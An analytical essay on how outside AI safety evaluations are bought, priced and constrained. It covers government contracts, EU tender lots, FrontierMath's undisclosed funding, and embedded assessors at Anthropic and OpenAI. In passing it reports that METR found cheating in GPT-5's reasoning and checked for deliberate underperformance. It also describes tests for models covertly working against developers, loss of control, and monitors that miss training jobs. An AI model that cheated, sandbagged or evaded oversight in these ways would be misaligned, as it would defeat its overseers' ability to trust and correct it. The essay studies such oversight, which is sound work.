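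Several serious questions get little outside attention. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. They also found little outside work on whether safeguards can stop a clearly defined threat, or on attackers who split a harmful job across several accounts so that each piece looks innocent. METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring that March began to address these gaps.

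### Why outsiders test these risks

The severity of the possible harm explains much of the pattern. A developer can correct a biased model after complaints, but it can't recall instructions for a biological weapon. It makes sense to spend the limited time before release on harms that can't be undone, and to leave bias to the many academics who can test for it later. The Frontier Model Forum lists a model's closeness to a danger threshold among the reasons for bringing in outsiders. A second opinion is also most useful when a developer is less sure of its own assessments. Anthropic wrote that it had become less confident in its assessments of automated AI research, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy.

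But developers write the policies that define these thresholds, so severity depends partly on their choices. Severity also doesn't explain why outsiders have done so little work on safety culture or on attacks split into parts, both of which bear on catastrophic risks.

Who tests also depends on who has the relevant skills. Apollo Research specialises in deception and SecureBio in biology, so a developer that wants an outside view of either can go to them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists the skills and information that evaluations require among the main difficulties in deciding who should create them. Nuclear risk is an extreme case because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

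The figures on social impacts help separate skill from developers' preferences, because developers don't select the academics. Sensitive content accounts for about half of the academics' and leaderboards' entries, and developers' reports also cover it more often than any other topic. Developers' preferences therefore probably don't fully explain the focus on it. One developer employee told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content is better understood and easier to measure than most of the other impacts. Convenience seems to shape what independent researchers choose to test as well.

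Missing skills can't explain the neglect of bias, however, since academics produced 465 entries on it. They also can't fully explain why some developers reported little about environmental costs, because those developers could have reported more and chose not to. Meta's release reports averaged 2.75 out of 3 on environmental costs, while OpenAI's averaged 0.29 and Anthropic's 0. All three companies know what hardware they use, and Meta's reports show that a developer can publish such information. Detail on environmental costs also fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023.

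Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with people at model developers support this reading. One interviewee said that developers often run evaluations only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because the subject has become sensitive. The sample is small and the interviews concern tests that developers run and report themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about why developers invite outsiders to test for some risks. Moderation labour has the only zero in the table, and outsiders can't supply the missing figures on content moderators' pay or on energy, because the developer holds the data.

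Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, suggests a less obvious motive. A finding that a model is alarmingly good at hacking or planning also advertises the model's capability, and developers can promote such findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in their cards. These findings could plausibly attract investors and some customers, but they also cost developers money. Because of the September model's greater cyber abilities, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in its filters, which still block some harmless work by paying users. A company that wanted only the publicity would have reason to keep its filters looser. Leicht's argument better explains which results a developer features than why it allows the tests.

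Philanthropists have their own priorities. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect, and that outside evaluators already struggle to get access. Funders can also choose topics to meet a government's needs, as when Founders Pledge funded manipulation tests for the EU AI Office. Dave and colleagues list media sentiment and past incidents among the influences on funders, which would favour risks already in the news.

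Funders' influence is hard to separate from developers', because an outside test before release usually needs both funding and the developer's permission. If foundations pay for specialists in biology and autonomy, developers will mainly receive offers of help in those areas, and may appear to have chosen them. Evaluators also choose what to test, and Brundage and colleagues report that those with more requests than time favour riskier systems and projects from which they will learn something new.

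The cards are consistent with the prediction that developers would pay mainly for tests that protect their own business, even though outsiders mostly test for catastrophes. In Anthropic's three cards, METR, which is funded by donations, examined the automation of AI research, and a government institute ran the cyber ranges. The firms that Anthropic hired tried to break the safeguards of a product about to go on sale, where an embarrassing failure would have hurt the company directly.

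This division fits the prediction, but three cards from one developer are weak evidence. They also can't show what Anthropic would do without regulation. It engages outside evaluators under a compliance framework that covers California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so some of its outside testing may be a response to regulators.

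## What public contracts show about prices and government priorities

Governments have to publish much of what they buy, and their award notices usually name the supplier, the task and the value. Developers rarely disclose these details about their own contracts, so public contracts are the best available evidence of what evaluators charge. However, a developer might pay more or less than a government for the same work.

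### What the British institute has bought

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that houses AISI, signs the institute's contracts. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) announced an early one, with Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. The firm won two more in September 2024. One, described in DSIT's notice of 4 October 2024, was for a suite of tests for the cyber abilities that would most increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, along with an argument that the suite was comprehensive. The other, described in DSIT's notice of 14 October, was for a research team to look for new attacks on AI systems and ways to block them, and to meet weekly with an AISI researcher.

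Other specialists worked on similar problems. According to DSIT's notice of November 2024, Faculty, a British AI company, was to map the safeguards of selected closed models and the ways an attacker might get round them. Gray Swan, an American security company, agreed to build private hacking exercises for DSIT and a benchmark of how easily attackers can talk an AI agent out of its safeguards. According to DSIT's notice of January 2026, RAND Europe was to find ways of spotting the risks that arise when operators of critical infrastructure adopt advanced AI.

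The largest contracts went to organisations with broader roles. Smarter Society administered a fund for outside evaluations, according to DSIT's notice of October 2025. DSIT's notice of January 2025 lists the consulting company Capgemini as a "Strategic Business Partner". The contract in DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation. A dash in the table marks a missing detail.

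| Supplier | Task | Value | Dates | Procedure | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluations, safeguards analysis, advice | £195,434, later £293,151 | 1 Feb to 25 Apr 2024 | Direct award | 1 |
| Pattern Labs | Suite of cyber evaluations | £459,000 | 17 Sep 2024 to 16 Jun 2025 | Call-off | – |
| Pattern Labs | Research on attacks and safeguards | £459,875 | 17 Sep 2024 to 16 Jun 2025 | Call-off | – |
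| Smarter Society | Administering an evaluation fund | £2,300,000 | 21 Oct 2024 to 31 Mar 2025 | Call-off | – |
| Faculty | Mapping safeguards and attacks | £298,630 | 11 Nov 2024 to 31 Mar 2025 | Call-off | – |
| Capgemini | Strategic partner | £1,875,000 | 19 Dec 2024 to 31 Mar 2025 | Call-off | – |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomy | £5,000,000 (initial estimate £2,500,000) | Signed 1 Jul 2025 | Call-off | 18 |
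| RAND Europe | Risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 | 5 Jan to 6 Jul 2026 | Call-off | – |
| Gray Swan | Cyber tests and agent safeguards | £440,000 | – | – | – |

In a call-off, the department picks from a standing list of approved suppliers, either directly or after a small competition. The label "call-off" therefore doesn't show whether any other supplier could bid.

Smarter Society and Capgemini account for £4.2 million of the table's £11.5 million. AISI wanted the fund to "massively increase" the number of tests it could use. If the £2.3 million includes payments to evaluators, as its size suggests, the public record shows only the intermediary, not who made the tests or what each one cost. AISI hired Capgemini partly to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", so the British government was trying to create suppliers as well as buy from them.

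The Smarter Society, Faculty and Capgemini contracts all ended on 31 March 2025, probably because the government's financial year ends that day. An evaluator that had hired specialists for the work would have needed another client in April.

Adding up the records can also produce misleading totals. DSIT published the Smarter Society award almost a year after the work began. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) has the same supplier, value and dates as the Faculty contract and is probably a duplicate listing. Some of AISI's spending isn't on evaluations, such as DSIT's June 2026 award to Avella Security for continued security and programme support.

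### From one bid to eighteen

In February 2024 DSIT approached only Pattern Labs, on the grounds that, for technical reasons, no other supplier could provide the services. In July 2025 it reported 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, for the contract that Rethink Priorities UK won.

The supply of evaluators probably grew over these 17 months, but these figures are poor evidence of how much. A direct award receives one bid because the buyer asks one firm, so the 2024 notice shows only that DSIT believed it had no alternative. The later contract was also about 25 times as large, and it covered research as well as tests, which would have interested organisations that could not have done Pattern Labs' job. Its notice also gives no indication of how many of the 18 bids were any good.

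DSIT's amended notice of April 2024 raised the value of the Pattern Labs contract by exactly 50%, from £195,434 to £293,151. DSIT moved the end date at the same time, so the extra money probably paid for extra weeks of work rather than a higher price from a sole supplier exploiting its position.

The two awards also treated price differently. The 2024 notice lists price as the only criterion, but there was only one bidder, so price didn't affect the outcome. For the 2025 contract, DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. Under a common scoring method, the cheapest bidder would get all 20 marks for price and a bidder asking twice as much would get 10. The more expensive bidder could make up the difference with a quality score about 15 percentage points higher. Weights like these let a good evaluator charge more than its costs, and in McLennan and Park's model auditors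 need such a margin to stay honest.

### What a month of work costs

Pattern Labs' first contract ran for 85 days, and its final value comes to roughly £105,000 a month. The firm's two nine-month contracts come to about £51,000 a month each, or £102,000 a month combined.

Those two contracts have the same dates and almost the same value, but they are separate. DSIT gave them different procurement references, closed bidding a day apart and described different work. The safeguards contract had a six-month term with an optional three-month extension. Its published value probably covers all nine months, since the published end date includes the extension, which works out to about £51,000 a month. If the value covered only the first six months, it would be about £77,000 a month.

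The similar monthly totals of £105,000 and £102,000 are weak evidence of a stable price, even though the first contract also combined cyber evaluations with work on safeguards, because none of the notices lists the number of people, days or tests that DSIT received. With 21 working days a month, £105,000 would pay for five specialists at £1,000 a day each, or two and a half at £2,000. Pattern Labs could have doubled its rates between February and September 2024 while supplying half as many people, and the monthly totals would hardly have changed.

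The contracts also differed in scope. The first included advice to an institute that was a few months old, while the later ones specified datasets, code and a comprehensive plan for cyber evaluations. Faculty's contract comes to about £64,000 a month and RAND Europe's to about £58,000, but mapping a model's defences is a different job from studying risks to infrastructure. These figures give a rough idea of what a government pays for a small specialist team, but they can't show whether one evaluator is cheaper than another or whether prices have risen.

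Public contracts are also not enough to test the prediction that developers with their own testing teams pay less per specialist day than governments do. That would require day rates from both kinds of buyer for similar work, but the contracts give only monthly totals, and only for governments.

### The EU's six lots

The European Commission's AI Office divided a tender for technical help into six lots, each open to separate bids. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the amounts available.

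| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.80 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2.00 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI | €1.80 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.20 million |
| 5 | Social risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.20 million |
| 6 | Software for testing models as agents | €1.08 million |

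A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the CBRN lot, as FAR.AI (2026) announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, but its announcement doesn't name the winners of that lot or the other four. METR's technical assistance contract with the AI Office may belong to one of these lots.

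If the consortium receives the full €1.8 million over three years, its six organisations will share €50,000 a month, a modest sum for work that includes building risk models, developing tests and attacking models' safeguards. Three years of predictable income may still be worth more to a small evaluator than a higher rate for three months, because a longer contract reduces the risk of hold-up.

Dividing the tender into lots fixed the subjects before anyone bid. There was no lot for evaluators who wanted to study developers' safety cultures, which outsiders have barely examined. But neither the bidders nor the companies whose models they would test could drop an awkward subject. The lots on manipulation and social risks make up 26% of the money, although outsiders who test models before release concentrate on weapons, hacking and deception. This fits the prediction that governments will pay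 for tests that mostly benefit third parties. However, the AI Office also has a law to enforce and may be buying the tests it needs to do so.

Within a lot, the questions are more open. FAR.AI will hold workshops with the AI Office to work out threat scenarios and danger thresholds, which will guide the tests. British contracts can give suppliers less freedom. One example is *AISI ChemBio*, a notice from the energy ministry (DESNZ), which shares a purchasing team with DSIT. Suppliers write questions and grading rubrics and provide human experts for comparison, while AISI decides what to test and gives detailed guidance for each item.

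Public tenders also reward skill with paperwork. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid, complained that EU contracts on AI usually go to the same consultants, most of whom know little about the subject. SamuelK advised organisations with fewer than 15 staff to find a partner. FAR.AI's win shows that specialists can succeed, and small firms such as EquiStamp can take part as subcontractors. But a subcontractor depends on both the government for the contract and the lead organisation for its share of the work.

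### American agreements and budgets

The US government has bought similar expertise with less commitment. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* invited bids for several basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future orders without obliging the agency to place any. NIST planned for each agreement to last a year, with four optional one-year extensions.

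SecureBio received one of these agreements in August 2025, with a ceiling of $3 million. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists a single order under it, dated that October, for about $332,000. Signature Science (2025), a Texas company, announced its selection the same month, also with a $3 million ceiling. CAISI could spend up to $3 million with the two companies if they share one ceiling, or $6 million if each has its own. Either way, adding up ceilings would greatly overstate what evaluators had earned. The remaining orders may never come, so a firm can't rely on them to pay specialists.

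When SecureBio joined FAR.AI's consortium, it described the European work as its second major government contract, after CAISI's. It plans to fit existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework (SecureBio, 2026). A firm that can sell the same test to more than one client is less vulnerable to losing one of them, but a flaw in that test could mislead two governments.

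CAISI has little to spend. Spending the full $3 million allowed under a single agreement would take almost a third of its $10 million annual budget. AISI's contract with Rethink Priorities UK alone is worth more than half of that sum.

The budget may grow. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, set out a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, even as money for NIST's laboratories as a whole would fall from $844 million to $729 million. In June 2026 a House committee also approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for the centre through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. (An authorisation permits spending,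 but Congress has to provide the money separately.)

### Governments that test for free

State institutes buy from evaluators and also compete with them. NIST's announcement of its May 2026 agreements with three developers mentions no fee. The agreements cover joint research and allow testing in classified facilities with experts from across government. A developer that takes part gets advice on improving its product from people whose access to secrets no commercial evaluator could match. NIST also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

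In the earlier bargaining example, an outside firm's test cost £300,000 to run and was worth £600,000 to the developer. Suppose a free government test already provides £350,000 of that benefit. The firm's test now adds only £250,000, which is less than it costs to run, so no price would suit both sides. The developer is better off and the government learns something, but the firm loses a sale.

Evaluators may even help to create their own competitors. AISI paid Pattern Labs to design cyber evaluations and advise on how to use them. If AISI can run those tests on every new model, the firm is paid once for tests whose results developers keep receiving for free. The firm may still be better off, since its three contracts brought in about £1.2 million and an institute with no testing budget of its own would have bought less.

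More free or cheap tests may be coming. In July 2026 NIST introduced a platform that will grade models using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October the AI company Scale, in partnership with CAISI (now CAISSI), published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). If large companies supply such tests free, perhaps for the prestige, SecureBio and Signature Science will find it harder to sell theirs.

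ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. A company that receives free tests has a commercial reason to want more of them, but OpenAI may also simply think the country needs a capable public tester.

There is little evidence that free tests replace paid ones. Anthropic had AISI test one model on simulated networks in July 2026, and still hired two firms to attack the cyber safeguards of its next model in September. Measuring how well a model can hack is different from trying to break its safeguards, so AISI's work may not have reduced demand for the firms' services. CAISI also focuses on a narrow set of dangers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. A firm that tests for deception or manipulation therefore faces less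 competition from CAISI.

A developer that wants to reassure customers also needs a result it can show them, and CAISI no longer publishes its research. Finding out whether governments displace evaluators would require comparing what developers spent on outside tests of a given risk before and after a state institute began testing for it. Those figures are in the developers' confidential contracts.

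### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added a second, more secretive route to government testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consultative role.

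The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in training is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

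Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers the government three days would still comply with the order. The government can't insist on a minimum, but it can persuade developers in ways private evaluators can't, because developers sell to government agencies and have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced the finished framework on 3 August without releasing its text or tests, or saying when companies would start using it. Keeping some hacking tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But outsiders then can't tell whether the government found a danger or whether a developer fixed it before release.

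The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on developers' money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But the same restrictions would make them dependent on government sponsors, and the work would go to a few established institutions, whose ranks small evaluators would struggle to join.

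## What access terms and payment disclosures show about independence

Nearly every evaluator depends on somebody, as the federal research centres do on their government sponsors, so calling one "independent" means little without the terms it works under. Seven questions bring out the terms that matter most:

1. Who chooses the evaluator?
2. Who pays it?
3. Does the pay depend on the findings?
4. Who sets the scope?
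5. How long does the testing last?
6. Who may edit or delay the report?
7. Who can end the arrangement?

An evaluator can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. METR takes no money from developers, which settles the questions about pay, but each developer still decides whether to give METR access. The list also leaves out influences that no contract records, such as friendships and hopes of a job.

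### What developers disclose about payment

OpenAI's policy that payment never depends on the result answers the third question. But the company doesn't disclose how much it pays or which assessors accept payment, so a reader of an outside test of GPT-5 can't tell whether OpenAI provides 2% of the tester's income or 60%. In the simple model of concealment described earlier, that difference could determine whether silence is profitable.

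Evaluators may not be free to disclose what they are paid. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, and one excerpt requires testers to keep "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" confidential. A firm with that contract would need OpenAI's consent to publish its fee.

Some evaluators announce their terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would take no payment, while OpenAI would cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. METR has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for an assessment that autumn but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

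Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Taken literally, the operational requirement would rule out anyone working inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic supplied the six METR staff with company equipment and workspace. The standard makes more sense if it only requires that an evaluator be able to carry on its other work without Anthropic's equipment, as METR probably could.

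Disclosures of current payments also leave out money that an evaluator might receive later. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, became one of OpenAI's assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Although the refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, the owners of any evaluator that a developer might buy have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, and the sale price could far exceed any testing fee.

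### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

The best-documented case of an undisclosed funder involves FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support only after this announcement.

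In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, explained that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the time of o3's launch. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch then clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

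OpenAI therefore paid for the test, owned it, held most of the answers and reported its own score, while its contract kept the funding secret. None of this proves that OpenAI cheated. Nor does the score of only about 10% that Epoch measured for the public version of o3 in April 2025, because OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested in December, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. The secrecy still did harm, because readers in December had no reason to ask whether the company announcing the score also had the answers.

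Besiroglu called the secrecy a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch promised to tell future contributors more clearly from the start who was paying and who could see their work.

Disclosures help readers judge when to be suspicious, and Epoch can use the 50 withheld solutions to check whether the suspicion is justified. A model that had learned the answers to the other 250 problems should do much better on them than on the 50 with withheld solutions. However, the check can detect only fairly large gaps. If a model could solve a quarter of the problems in each group without having learned the answers, and the groups were equally hard, chance alone would often produce a gap of several percentage points. Only a gap of more than about 13 points would be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

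### How long testers get

METR wrote in April 2025 that it had tested o3 in a "relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, and that it expected more effort would have produced higher scores. That July, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published survey answers in which OpenAI said the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had worked with it on testing. OpenAI also said outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. The two accounts are compatible, because a list of testers and versions doesn't show how long each tester had.

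Suppose a team needs ten working days, on average, to find a particular flaw, and is equally likely to find it on any day. Its chance of finding the flaw is about 26% in three days, 63% in ten days, and over 99% in eleven weeks. A clean report after three days is therefore weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist, even if the evaluator is honest.

After o3, METR got better information. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called its evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. This exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) listed access to the final model, its raw reasoning and a version without guardrails.

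METR's time has also increased, at least at Anthropic. It had ten business days with Anthropic's September 2026 model. Bot Mutiny reports that, for a broader study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and that they held about fifteen interviews. But testers told Axios that they now get days where they once had weeks, so METR's experience isn't typical.

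Giving outside testers more days just before launch wouldn't address every risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The Hugging Face accident in July began much earlier in development than outside testers usually start work. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by sending questions to a finished model.

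### Permission to publish

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published show how much control a developer can have over a report. One excerpt allows a tester to use its work for research, publication or education if the use is non-commercial, the tester discloses no confidential information, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit its grounds for refusing approval.

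The broad definition of confidential information covers the outputs of any model version that the public can't use when the tester wants to publish. OpenAI doesn't normally release the version with the safeguards off, so an alarming result from that version could stay confidential after the ordinary version goes on sale. The looser terms in another excerpt end most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and free academic results that come from a publicly available version.

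OpenAI's review has sometimes removed little of importance. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, said the GPT-5 report left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, but that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Even so, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers can check for trade secrets, but the role of communications staff is harder to justify on grounds of confidentiality or accuracy because their job is to protect the company's image.

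Anthropic has redacted more as METR's access has grown. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR reported that Anthropic had shown it both the full and redacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR could therefore judge whether the missing passages mattered. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones in general terms.

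Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, especially if racing between companies is a danger. Deeper access also leads to more redactions, because an evaluator who sees a company's training data has more secrets to leave out. The public may still learn more from that evaluator's heavily redacted report than from a complete report by someone who had little access.

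But the public then has to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its conclusions depended heavily on judgement. Cotra (2026) had warned of this problem about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on judgements that nobody else can examine. Redactions therefore make METR's conclusions harder to check than those of an accountant who withholds a client's invoices but follows accepted rules for adding them up.

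### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic announced how it would keep its promise of employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A dash in the table marks a missing detail.

| Evaluator and host | Staff and time | Subject | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessment, with employee-like access | None, but free tokens and equipment | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
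| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | – | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None, but free computing and equipment | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
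| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Model internals during training | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model gets rewards for good results. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.)

OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay can protect the public if a report describes a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it can also keep unfavorable findings from the public until after a launch. A fixed limit on the length of the delay would therefore matter more than OpenAI's right to ask for one.

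Anthropic gives METR the best terms in the table. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic promises METR narrow redactions, but it had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November report. METR began that work in August, so the narrower terms may not have applied to it.

OpenAI set the outer limits of each assessment. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas and seven principles for outside assessors that the company published in September. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before anyone published them. METR may now set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one selected training run, so it cannot find out whether a smaller run went worse.

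Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant each request. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. System cards almost never include this information, so Transluce's disclosure could reveal more about scope than dozens of them do.

Transluce staff who take part also need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. But a company that can reject individuals could use that power to keep out a persistent critic, and the public would probably not hear about it.

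Rules about conversations with employees may limit the assessors more than any redaction. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion. If an engineer mentions, for example, that a monitoring system misses certain training jobs, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what was left out.

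Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it hopes for broader access in a follow-up in early 2027.

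Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September. Both judgements seem right. The assessors will see things that outsiders couldn't see a year ago, including checkpoints saved during training and records from the company's monitoring systems, but still much less than an employee sees.

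The limits may already have affected the results. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them. Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This right leaves the limits in place but stops a developer from presenting a narrow test as a broad one.

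The most serious restriction in the table bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will have access to at least one. The July accident showed why internal models matter. If Transluce finds a similar danger, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The committee oversees the company's safety work, so reporting to it is a real check on managers who might prefer to ignore the finding, but the public would not learn of the finding this way.

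### Minimum terms for buyers and sellers

Each evaluator has negotiated its own terms, and a developer can choose the one that asks for least. Evaluators could prevent this by agreeing on minimum terms that they all insist on. The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' own standards group, has published AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare the terms of a six-week study at OpenAI with those of a longer one at Anthropic without piecing them together from blog posts.

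Disclosing whether access met a standard is weaker than refusing to work below that standard, because an evaluator could report that a developer had denied it an important form of access and still do the evaluation. Evaluators would have more leverage if they refused together, since developers have few other qualified outsiders to turn to. But while outside testing remains voluntary, developers can use their own staff instead, so terms they find too demanding might lead to fewer outside tests.

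The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on outside assessments gave the buyers' view and stressed security as well as rigour. To a developer, vetting staff, limiting access and checking reports are ordinary precautions against theft. An evaluator that leaked a model's weights could do more harm than most of the flaws it was looking for. Anthropic adds that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors.

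These concerns justify a developer's control over its secrets, but not over an evaluator's conclusions. Apollo's terms separate the two fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. This separation will be hard to enforce when the unfavourable finding is itself secret, such as a finding that a new training method makes models more deceptive.

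### The charge of capture

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) accuses METR of something similar to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to watch. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many of these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

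Gyges' other main argument concerns the seventh question on the list. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. The comparison does fail on this point. Expelling METR would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but it could more easily let the arrangement lapse or offer a little less access each time.

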